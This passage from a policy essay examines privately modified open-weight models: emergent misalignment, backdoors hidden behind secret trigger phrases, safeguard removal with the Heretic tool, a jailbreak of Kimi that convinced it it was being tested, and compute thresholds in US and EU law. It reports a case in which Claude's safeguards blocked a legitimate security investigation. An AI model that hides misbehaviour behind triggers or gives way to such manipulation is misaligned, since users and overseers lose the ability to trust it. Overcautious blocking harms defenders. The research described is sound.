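Part of the disagreement comes from the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein mainly used insecure code. Domingues and colleagues used it too, and it produced an average misalignment rate of zero on the original eight questions, although discrimination rose on their wider test. Most of the damage in their smaller models came from other data, such as bad advice. The two groups therefore roughly agree that insecure code does little to home-sized models. They still disagree about model size, because the link with size became stronger when Schreiber and Goldstein switched to medical data. Domingues and colleagues trained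 each model only once on each dataset, so I wouldn't read much into small differences in the table.

The researchers suspect that the seemingly reassuring result for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the most popular models among private users, may partly reflect their method. The model has an unusual design, and their adapter left one kind of component untouched in 48 of its 64 layers. Someone who also trained those components might get a worse result.

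The measured rate of misalignment also depends on how researchers score the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers with different judging models and cut-off rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on odd but harmless data, and found rates of 5.88% for unpopular tastes in art and 4.52% for toilet humour. A rate of 5% in another study could therefore come from the scoring or from the strangeness of the data. The higher rates in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) are harder to explain this way. Its models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 26.8% of the time after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice.

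Emergent misalignment is probably rare in private fine-tuning. Few hobbyists would train a model on thousands of pieces of deliberately bad advice, and even when the data are bad, a little ordinary training often hides or reverses the effect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained six models on bad advice mixed with normal conversations, and only one became significantly misaligned, at 18%. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid misalignment in five of seven cases by stopping the training early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the task. An agent that retrains a model overnight on records of its own work (example 5) is more worrying, because it may use records that nobody has read.

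### Models that pass the test

The automatic checks on uploads described earlier are only worth running if they can detect damaged models. They should work well on models that have simply stopped refusing, since a check only has to make some harmful requests and count the refusals.

Standard test questions can miss emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rate was 25.0%. The rate with that instruction was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

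In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The model behaved well on the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. The educational version of insecure code, which had looked harmless in the original study, also caused misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test questions contained cues from the training data.

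Testers will rarely know which cues to try, especially if they have not seen the training data. Further training on good examples can also leave some misalignment in place. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, but the models still showed some misalignment when prompts resembled code.

Someone who modifies a model can also hide the damage on purpose. Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a harmfulness rate of only 4.2% on their normal test. When they added a secret phrase to the same requests, the rate was 63.3%. Passing a standard test is therefore decent evidence that an honest modifier has not removed the safeguards by accident, but weak evidence that a dishonest one has left them in place.

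### Gains in ability

Removing a model's refusals gives users access to abilities the model already had. Other modifications add new abilities, and these could matter more for risk because they can make a model more capable than the version its developer tested.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how large these gains are. Their measure is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C gets better at some task after a modification. If an unmodified model would have needed C′ to do equally well, then:

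compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means the modification helped as much as using five times the training compute would have. Most of the surveyed methods had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

| Method | Gain on some tasks | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
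| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | More than 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 | None | 10 times higher |
| Running the model as an agent | More than 10 | None | About 80 times higher |
| Generating 100 answers and having a verifier pick one | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

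This complicates any rule that measures risk by training compute. If a modification improves performance on a task as much as five times the training compute would, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP performs that task like one trained with 10^26 FLOP. Two of the methods in the table involve no training, so they add nothing to a model's training compute.

Less than 1% of the original training compute can still be a lot for a private person. The 8-billion-parameter model in the first section took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Fine-tuning with 0.01% of that would take about 17 days on the same gaming card, and 0.1% would take five and a half months. The real times may be shorter, because small models now train on far more text than they did in 2023, so the same fine-tuning is a smaller share of the total. Still, a hobbyist with one evening is more likely to get gains from prompts and software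 than from training.

The estimates are also easy to misuse. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single number. Many of the gains are narrow, so a model that gains a factor of 20 at arithmetic does not generally perform like a model with 20 times the compute. The most extreme case is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions, which gained a factor of more than 3,900 at following instructions and nothing on many other language tasks.

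The estimates also date from 2023. Developers have since built tool use and step-by-step reasoning into their models, so a modifier who added them today would gain much less. Newer methods may have taken their place, but the 2023 estimates do not cover them.

Recent experiments show that fine-tuning can also make a model less capable. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, average changes on three tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following ranged from a loss of 6.7 percentage points to a gain of 1.3. The researchers were trying to induce bad behaviour, not to improve the models, so these results are weak evidence of what a skilled modifier could achieve.

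### Altered models in circulation

Removing safeguards used to take some expertise. In late 2025, Weidmann released Heretic, a free abliteration tool that automates the process. In May 2026, the Financial Times used it to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes without specialist hardware (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reprinted in The Irish Times). The altered model answered a question about lethal doses of ricin that the original had refused. In tests by the Financial Times and the AI safety company Alice, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote stories describing child sexual abuse and code for stealing credit card details.

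Google replied that abliteration is a known problem for all open models and that it tests its models before release. Meta declined to comment. GitHub, which hosts Heretic's code, said it allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value.

Heretic seems to have increased the supply of altered models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted about 89 new ones a month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of people or groups making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

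Several other counts differ mainly in what they include. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, used the broadest definition. WXXI News and CBS News relied on the models Hugging Face lists as abliterated, and Weidmann gave the Financial Times his own figure for Heretic.

| Source | Date | What it counts | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | To March 2025 | Uncensored language models of all kinds | 11,598 |
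| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original models with safeguards removed | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Weidmann, in The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with Heretic | More than 3,500 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Abliterated models | More than 6,000 (about 600 in 2024) |
| CBS News | Later in 2026 | Search results for "abliterated" | More than 8,000 |

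*Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face at the end of February 2026. The models in 10a Labs' collection, including copies and merges, equal less than half a percent of that number. Most private modifications that people publish therefore do not deliberately remove safeguards, which supports the premise that most changes add little risk, at least of that kind.

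Download counts are harder to interpret. Weidmann says that people have downloaded models made with Heretic 13 million times. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted more than 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading open models between November 2023 and March 2026, so downloads of Heretic's models would equal about 0.4% of that. The share in recent months is probably higher, because Heretic had existed for only about half a year. The 11,598 models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total, but a few very popular models pull up the average. Downloads also don't measure the number of users, because one person or automated program may download the same model many times.

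An altered model is hard to remove once it is popular. 10a Labs found that other users repackage each original an average of 2.4 times, usually in compressed form for home computers. Three accounts made 52% of these copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models are still in circulation, according to 10a Labs. These few accounts may be easier to reach than a thousand scattered modifiers.

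### What people do with them

10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub built on altered models. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious because they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could be used for good or bad purposes. The largest group overall was general-purpose chatbots.

The 25% figure needs some caution because a language model did the sorting, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement. A project advertised as a malware generator may also not produce working malware. Most of these projects seem to have small audiences. All 1,643 together had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), or around seven each. However, 10a Labs could see only public projects, and a competent criminal has no reason to publish one.

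Reports of actual misuse are mostly anecdotes. An NPR report carried by WXXI News describes people on X who said they had used abliterated models to make pornography. Someone in a chat room of Islamic State supporters claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI how much explosive it would take to destroy Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted AI to make scam calls.

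In late April 2026, researchers from a counterterrorism consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that people could use this software to "build weapons of mass destruction". The demonstration showed lawmakers what these models will produce, but it could not show that the models would enable anyone to build a working weapon.

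Samuel Hunter, one of the consortium's scientists, worries less about the information that modified models give than about the encouragement. Some abliterated models respond enthusiastically to a plan for a bomb, and he fears the effect on someone who has nobody else to talk to. Most tests measure a different mechanism, and this one would not require the model to provide any information that isn't already in a library.

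### From answers to harm

A harmful answer leads to harm only if someone wants to act on it, the answer is correct, it helps more than the alternatives would have, and the person carries out the plan. The Financial Times and Alice tests establish only that the altered models give such answers, without comparing them with what a search engine or an unmodified model would have provided.

Malicious users can also get dangerous help from unmodified models. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard got Moonshot's open model Kimi 2.6 to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons without changing its weights, by convincing it that it was in a test environment. That took a week, while Heretic can remove a model's safeguards in minutes. WXXI News reports that people have also used ordinary chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence. Removing an open model's safeguards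 therefore saves a malicious user time and effort, but often doesn't provide anything they couldn't get another way.

There is little measured harm from altered models. None of the accounts above connects an altered language model to a completed attack or an identified victim. Image generators are the main exception. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that altered versions have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material.

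The lack of traced cases is more reassuring about some harms than others. Thousands of slightly better scam messages could cause real losses without anyone tracing them to a model, because the model runs offline and the police would usually need the scammer's computer to identify it. Mass-casualty attacks would be hard to miss, so we can infer more about them from the lack of traced cases. But that evidence covers only the models people have had so far, not the stronger open models to come.

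### Security work and research

Some people need models that do not refuse. Noam Schwartz, the head of Alice, told NPR that altered models help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals, and Hunter said that police might use them to simulate possible terrorist attacks. 10a Labs found 257 cybersecurity tools among the projects in its collection.

In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face staff tried to investigate with Anthropic's closed Claude models. According to CBS News, the models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. This is good evidence that refusals can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence for removing safeguards, because CBS News does not report that anyone had altered the open models.

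More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that open models make it easier to find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a few days later that open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

Research benefits are easier to document. Chan and colleagues note that fine-tuning lets universities and independent researchers study how models work, and lets volunteers adapt models to minority languages that a large developer would never support. Casper and colleagues point to safety research on DeepSeek's R1, an open model that was close to the frontier when released. Much of what is known about emergent misalignment also comes from researchers who deliberately made models worse. A rule that treated every harmful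 fine-tune as misuse would have covered their work, and an authority looking only at their training data would have struggled to distinguish them from people with bad intentions.

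## American thresholds based on computation and cost

American lawmakers seeking to regulate powerful AI models have mostly identified them by the computation used in training, sometimes together with its cost. California's legislature did this in a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, and again in a 2025 law that took effect in January 2026. New York copied the California definition, and the US Commerce Department used the same figure, 10^26 FLOP, in an export rule that it dropped within months. In all four cases, the drafters also had to decide when someone who modifies another party's model takes on duties of their own.

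### SB 1047 and its fine-tuning threshold

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually known as SB 1047, would have placed duties on anyone who developed a "covered model". Until 2027, there were two ways to make one:

- training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of more than $100 million
- fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million

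The developer estimated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of the work, so later price changes made no difference.

Anyone who crossed the fine-tuning threshold would have become a "developer", with the same duties as a company that trained a covered model from scratch. They would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the weights, test whether the model could enable mass casualties or major cyberattacks, and pay for a yearly audit. They could not have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk. The bill's definition of a "person" included individuals, so private modifiers would have been exempt only because their projects were small.

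No hobbyist would have come close to the threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost at least $30 million at the prices used earlier (at least $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, or about $1 for every 10^18). The home fine-tuning job of two hours and forty minutes would cost about 50 cents in rented computing, and a night's work by the agent in example 5 would cost about $1.40.

Anyone whose modification fell below the threshold had no duties under the bill, and responsibility stayed with the original developer. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent its model and any "covered model derivatives" from causing a catastrophe, and had to consider in its tests what other people might do to the model. It also had to be able to shut down the copies it controlled, but not copies on other people's computers.

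The bill's definition of a derivative seems to have contained a drafting mistake. It covered copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for 50 cents was neither a covered model nor a derivative, so the original developer's duties did not extend to it. An abliterated copy probably was a derivative, because the bill separately listed modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning". A court would probably have rejected the literal reading, since the bill called for a liberal interpretation in line with its purposes.

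### The August 2024 amendments

An earlier version of the bill set the fine-tuning threshold at 3 × 10^25 FLOP with no dollar amount, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Starting in 2027, a state agency could also have changed the compute figure, and could have lowered it enough to cover small businesses or hobbyists.

The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, added the $10 million condition in August 2024. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, described the condition as a permanent protection for open-source developers that no agency could change. The final text supports this, since the agency could adjust only the compute figures and the dollar amount changed only with inflation. A later legislature could still have changed the condition.

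At 2024 prices the new condition had no immediate effect, because any job of 3 × 10^25 FLOP already cost about $30 million, three times the $10 million threshold. But it limited the agency's power to regulate smaller jobs. Even if the agency had cut the compute threshold to 10^18 FLOP, low enough to cover example 5, that job would still have been exempt because it cost only $1.40. At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, no fine-tuning run smaller than 10^25 FLOP could have triggered duties.

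Under the amendments, only a person's own fine-tuning would count because, as Calvin explained, people who download an open model may not know how much fine-tuning others have already done. If ten strangers each fine-tuned a covered model in turn with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but none of them would become a developer.

This rule could have encouraged a company to split one large job among ten contractors. Calvin answered that ordinary common-law principles would stop people from coordinating to evade the threshold. The bill also defined a person to include any "group of persons acting in concert", so a court could have treated the ten contractors as one developer.

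### Objections and the veto

The bill's opponents included Meta, Google, OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several Democratic members of Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that Congress, not individual states, should regulate frontier AI. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, concluded after the bill was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

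The objection most relevant to private modifiers came from Meta and Li, who argued that a company cannot control what strangers do with published weights, so holding it responsible for their changes would discourage it from publishing any. Hobbyists would then have no legal duties but fewer good models to modify. The August amendments only partly met this concern. They made clear that a developer was responsible only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm, which excluded cases where an attacker could have done the same harm just as easily without the model. But a company with a very capable open model would still have had to judge, before release, how dangerous it could become once other people used or modified it.

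Many of the bill's opponents had wanted it to cover less, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, for a different reason. He wrote that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

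Exactly a year later Newsom signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold.

### Whether a small change can make someone a frontier developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, mostly requires companies to publish information about their safety practices. Unlike SB 1047, it does not forbid releasing a dangerous model, and it has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

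Suppose a frontier model was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and its weights are public. If someone fine-tunes it on their own letters with 10^18 FLOP, the total rises to 2.00000001 × 10^26 FLOP. The altered copy is still a frontier model, so that person has, in a sense, trained one.

A "frontier developer" must also have trained, or started to train, a frontier model, and must be someone who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the person with the letters used 10^18, so on the most natural reading they are not a frontier developer.

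Attributing the original training run to a modifier stretches the phrase "has used", because downloading a file does not use the computing that produced it. It also conflicts with the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A lawyer could still argue that a modifier meets the threshold by building on that run, because the threshold's definition counts it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the definition counts compute cumulatively, but cumulative counting determines only which models are frontier models, not who is responsible for them.

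Under the natural reading, two companies could together produce a frontier model without either being a frontier developer. If one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could make the result a frontier model, but neither company used enough computing to be a frontier developer. A single company that did all the work would be covered.

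### The $500 million revenue tier

SB 53 has a second tier for "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| | Every frontier developer | Only large frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before or at release | Publish basic facts about the model, its intended uses and any restrictions | Also summarise assessments of catastrophic risk |
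| Continuing duties | Report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Fines under the Act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The tier would protect private modifiers even if a court adopted the broader reading. If the court treated the person in example 3 as a frontier developer, that person would have to publish a short description of the model, which an ordinary Hugging Face model page could provide, and file a report if something went badly wrong. They also could not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The Act's fines would not apply to any of these duties. The person in example 2 would not have to publish the description, because that duty begins only when someone makes the model available to others.

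Revenue is a reasonable measure of who can afford compliance staff, and counting affiliates' revenue prevents a large company from using a small subsidiary to qualify for the lower tier. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales would fall in the lower tier, however capable its model.

SB 53 also handles marginal risk more carefully than its predecessor, SB 1047. Both exclude harm from information that people could get elsewhere. SB 1047 compared a model with every source other than covered models and their derivatives, so a smaller AI model could have counted as an alternative source. SB 53 compares a model only with sources other than foundation models, its term for general-purpose models, so a release doesn't look harmless just because a slightly weaker model is already online.

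### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out closer to SB 1047. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs. Distillation can be cheap, so some home-made models could have been covered, but the duties fell only on developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total.

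Hochul signed the Act on the condition that lawmakers would amend it. She approved the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendments removed the cost condition, the provision on distillation, the yearly audit requirement and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* now repeats California's definitions almost word for word, including the reference to computing power that a person "has used, or intends to use". The conclusion for private modifiers is therefore the same as in California, though it is even clearer that the law could in principle reach an individual, because New York's definition of a person expressly includes individuals.

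The differences mainly affect companies. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents instead of California's 15 days, fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and a registration-like disclosure statement for large frontier developers. One badly drafted clause sets penalties for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without that statement, and the Act never defines "large frontier model". But only large frontier developers have to file the statement, so the clause should not affect someone running a model at home. New York also exempts universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

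Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or otherwise substantially modify frontier models to check whether they are covered. That is sensible for a business planning a very large training run, but the text gives hobbyists little reason for concern.

Outside modifications can still complicate the original developer's reporting. When Hochul signed the first version of the Act, her agreement with lawmakers allowed developers to describe the limits of their knowledge when reporting on a model that an unrelated third party had changed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The reporting section of the amended Act doesn't include this allowance.

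### The 2025 export rule

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on exports of AI chips and model weights. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it did not control open weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) put this threshold at roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time.

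The drafters also had to deal with closed models built on open ones, since a company could download an open model, train it a little further and keep the result secret. According to Perkins Coie, the rule controlled such a model only if the additional training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25% of the total training operations. This exempted more models than either limit alone would have.

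It is less clear what the 25% was a percentage of. If the total included the added training, the fixed number would have been pointless. The rule covered only models above 10^26 operations, and 25% of anything above 10^26 is more than 2.5 × 10^25, so the percentage would always have been the higher number. The fixed number only makes a difference if the 25% refers to the original open model. For example:

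| Training of the original open model | 25% of it | Added training allowed without control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 |

Another part of the rule supports this reading. It let approved data-centre operators fine-tune controlled models in places where they could not train new ones, provided the fine-tuning used no more than 25% of the training operations "of the original AI model" (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025, copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents).

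The rule was more flexible than the state laws in that it exempted closed models trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open model. The threshold would therefore have risen automatically as open models improved. This exemption was based on marginal risk, since requiring a licence for a closed model would have achieved little if the public could already download an equally capable one.

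Nobody found out how well this would work, because BIS announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

### Why lawmakers chose computation and cost

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's thresholds every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

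Training compute does well on all three. A developer can estimate it in advance with the standard formula, whereas tests of dangerous abilities can be run only once the model exists, and different testers may disagree. Very large training runs also need data centres whose chips, electricity use and bills leave evidence. SB 1047 would have used this by requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model. A cluster would have counted if it could perform 10^20 operations per second, which could take as many as two million of the gaming cards in the earlier examples.

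A high threshold also exempts nearly everyone else. The governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is the best available first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, but that regulators should not use it alone to decide what a developer must do. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto, co-led by Fei-Fei Li, reached a similar view in 2025.

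As chips improve, computation gets cheaper, so a fixed compute threshold gradually reaches smaller organisations, while a fixed cost threshold gradually exempts projects that use more computation. SB 1047 would have covered only models above both thresholds, which would have kept small organisations out but let the exemption grow. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have only the compute threshold, and use revenue to determine which developers face the heavier duties.

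Individuals will stay below the fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP for a long time. If the price of computing halves every two years, the cost of that much computation will fall from $100 million to $10,000 in about 27 years.

### What computation misses

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She cited the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the year before with more than 20 times as many parameters. By the standard formula, training the smaller model took about a fifth as much compute.

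Progress of this kind makes any fixed compute threshold less effective over time. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today could be matched with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP two years later, far below the threshold. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier may in future pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

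Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made the weakness more obvious. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the threshold, yet R1 came close to the best American models of early 2025. DeepSeek said the additional training that turned the base model into R1 cost about $294,000. Under SB 1047, that change would have been far too cheap to count even if the base model had been covered.

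Much smaller projects have also made models more capable. For *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions. This took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $20 to rent. They also made the model continue reasoning when it would have stopped early. Its score on a difficult mathematics exam rose from 8 out of 30 to 17, higher than that of OpenAI's o1-preview. By a rough estimate, the fine-tuning took 10^19 FLOP, about one three-millionth of SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold.

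The s1 result calls for some caution because the exam had only 30 questions. The Qwen model had also probably learned most of the mathematics already, so the fine-tuning mainly improved its use of that knowledge. But the result does show that a low fine-tuning cost doesn't guarantee a small gain in ability.

Thresholds based on training also ignore the computation used to run a model. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could undermine them, because a model below the threshold can perform like a larger one if it uses more computation on each answer. That could also limit private users, since they would have to pay for the extra computation every time. Someone with one gaming graphics card cannot run a large model for hours on thousands of problems at once.

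### Where the five examples fall

None of the five modifiers would have had duties under SB 1047, and probably none has duties under SB 53 or will have them under the RAISE Act.

| Example | SB 1047 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Model trained on letters, kept at home | No duties | No duties |
| 2. Safeguards removed, kept at home | None for the modifier; the original developer had to plan for such changes if its model was covered | No duties |
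| 3. Safeguards removed, published | The same as example 2 | Probably none; at most a short public description and incident reports, with no fines |
| 4. Image generator, published | No duties | No duties |
| 5. Agent that retrains a small model | No duties | No duties |

In examples 2 and 3, even the original developer's duties would not apply, because models small enough to run at home are trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A 27-billion-parameter model such as Qwen3.8-27B would reach that threshold only if its developer trained it on about 617 trillion tokens, some 40 times the 15 trillion in the first section's example. SB 1047 would therefore not have covered the original or any altered copy. The largest open models may come closer to the threshold, but few private users can run them at home.

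Lowering the thresholds would not fix this. Abliteration takes so little computing that any compute or cost threshold low enough to cover example 3 would already cover example 1. Such thresholds can identify the original models that deserve attention and protect hobbyists well, but they cannot separate a hobbyist's harmless changes from dangerous ones.

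## The EU's one-third rule for modified models

The EU's AI Act covers much smaller models than the American laws do. Its rules for "general-purpose AI models" apply to models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is a thousandth of the American one, and the 8-billion-parameter model in the first section was trained with seven times the compute it specifies. Many of the models that people fine-tune at home are therefore general-purpose models, so the Commission, which enforces these rules, had to decide when modifying one makes someone responsible for it.

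The duties fall on a model's "provider", the person or body that develops it and places it on the market under their own name. Individuals can be providers, whether or not they charge for the model. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

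The Act acknowledges that people can fine-tune one model into a new one, but it does not specify how much change that takes. The Commission's guidelines fill the gap. A modifier becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if all of these are true:

1. The original is a general-purpose model.
2. The modifier is not the original provider and is not working on its behalf.
3. The change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for this is that the modification used more than a third as much training compute as the original model.
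4. The modifier places the result on the market.

Condition 2 means that original developers never create a new model by further training their own, however much compute they use. The Commission made this explicit only in the final guidelines, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick. Someone who fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's servers may not count as the modifier, because the Commission considers who controls the weights.

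The relationship between the two halves of condition 3 is less clear. Under the written test, the change must be significant, and the compute figure only indicates that it is. The law firm CMS calls the figure a rule of thumb in *General-purpose AI models*. But the European Commission treats it almost as a fixed limit in its published answers to common questions, where it tells modifiers that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute.

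Suppose another company had turned DeepSeek's base model into R1. At the price used earlier ($1 for every 10^18 FLOP), the $294,000 of additional training would have bought about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 9% of the compute used for the base model. The company would have been well below the one-third threshold, even though the training brought the model close to the frontier, which is surely a significant change in capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

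### The one-third calculation

The 8-billion-parameter model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so its line is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. By the standard formula, a modifier would reach this line with:

(2.4 × 10^23) / (6 × 8 × 10^9) = 5 × 10^12 tokens

Five trillion tokens is a third of the original 15 trillion, because the number of parameters appears in both training runs and cancels out:

(6 × parameters × new tokens) / (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens / original tokens

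For ordinary fine-tuning, the rule therefore compares amounts of text. The home job in the first section used 10 million tokens, and the threshold is 5 trillion, which is 500,000 times as many. The same gaming card would need about 152 years to process that much text, and renting the computing power would cost about $240,000.

Developers often publish a model's parameter count but not how much text they trained it on. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed line:

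- a third of 10^25 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original has systemic risk
- a third of 10^23 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^22, for any other general-purpose model

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the fixed threshold would equal about 690 billion tokens, roughly a seventh of the threshold based on its actual training compute. When a developer keeps its training figures secret, the rule is therefore usually stricter for everyone who modifies its model.

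An earlier version set thresholds much closer to what private users could reach. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Commission's April 2025 draft used fixed thresholds for everyone, at 3 × 10^21 FLOP for most general-purpose models and 3 × 10^24 FLOP for those with systemic risk. Reaching the lower threshold would have cost about $3,000 in rented computing, or taken just under two years on one gaming card. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the final threshold is 80 times higher than the draft one.

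### Why larger models have higher lines

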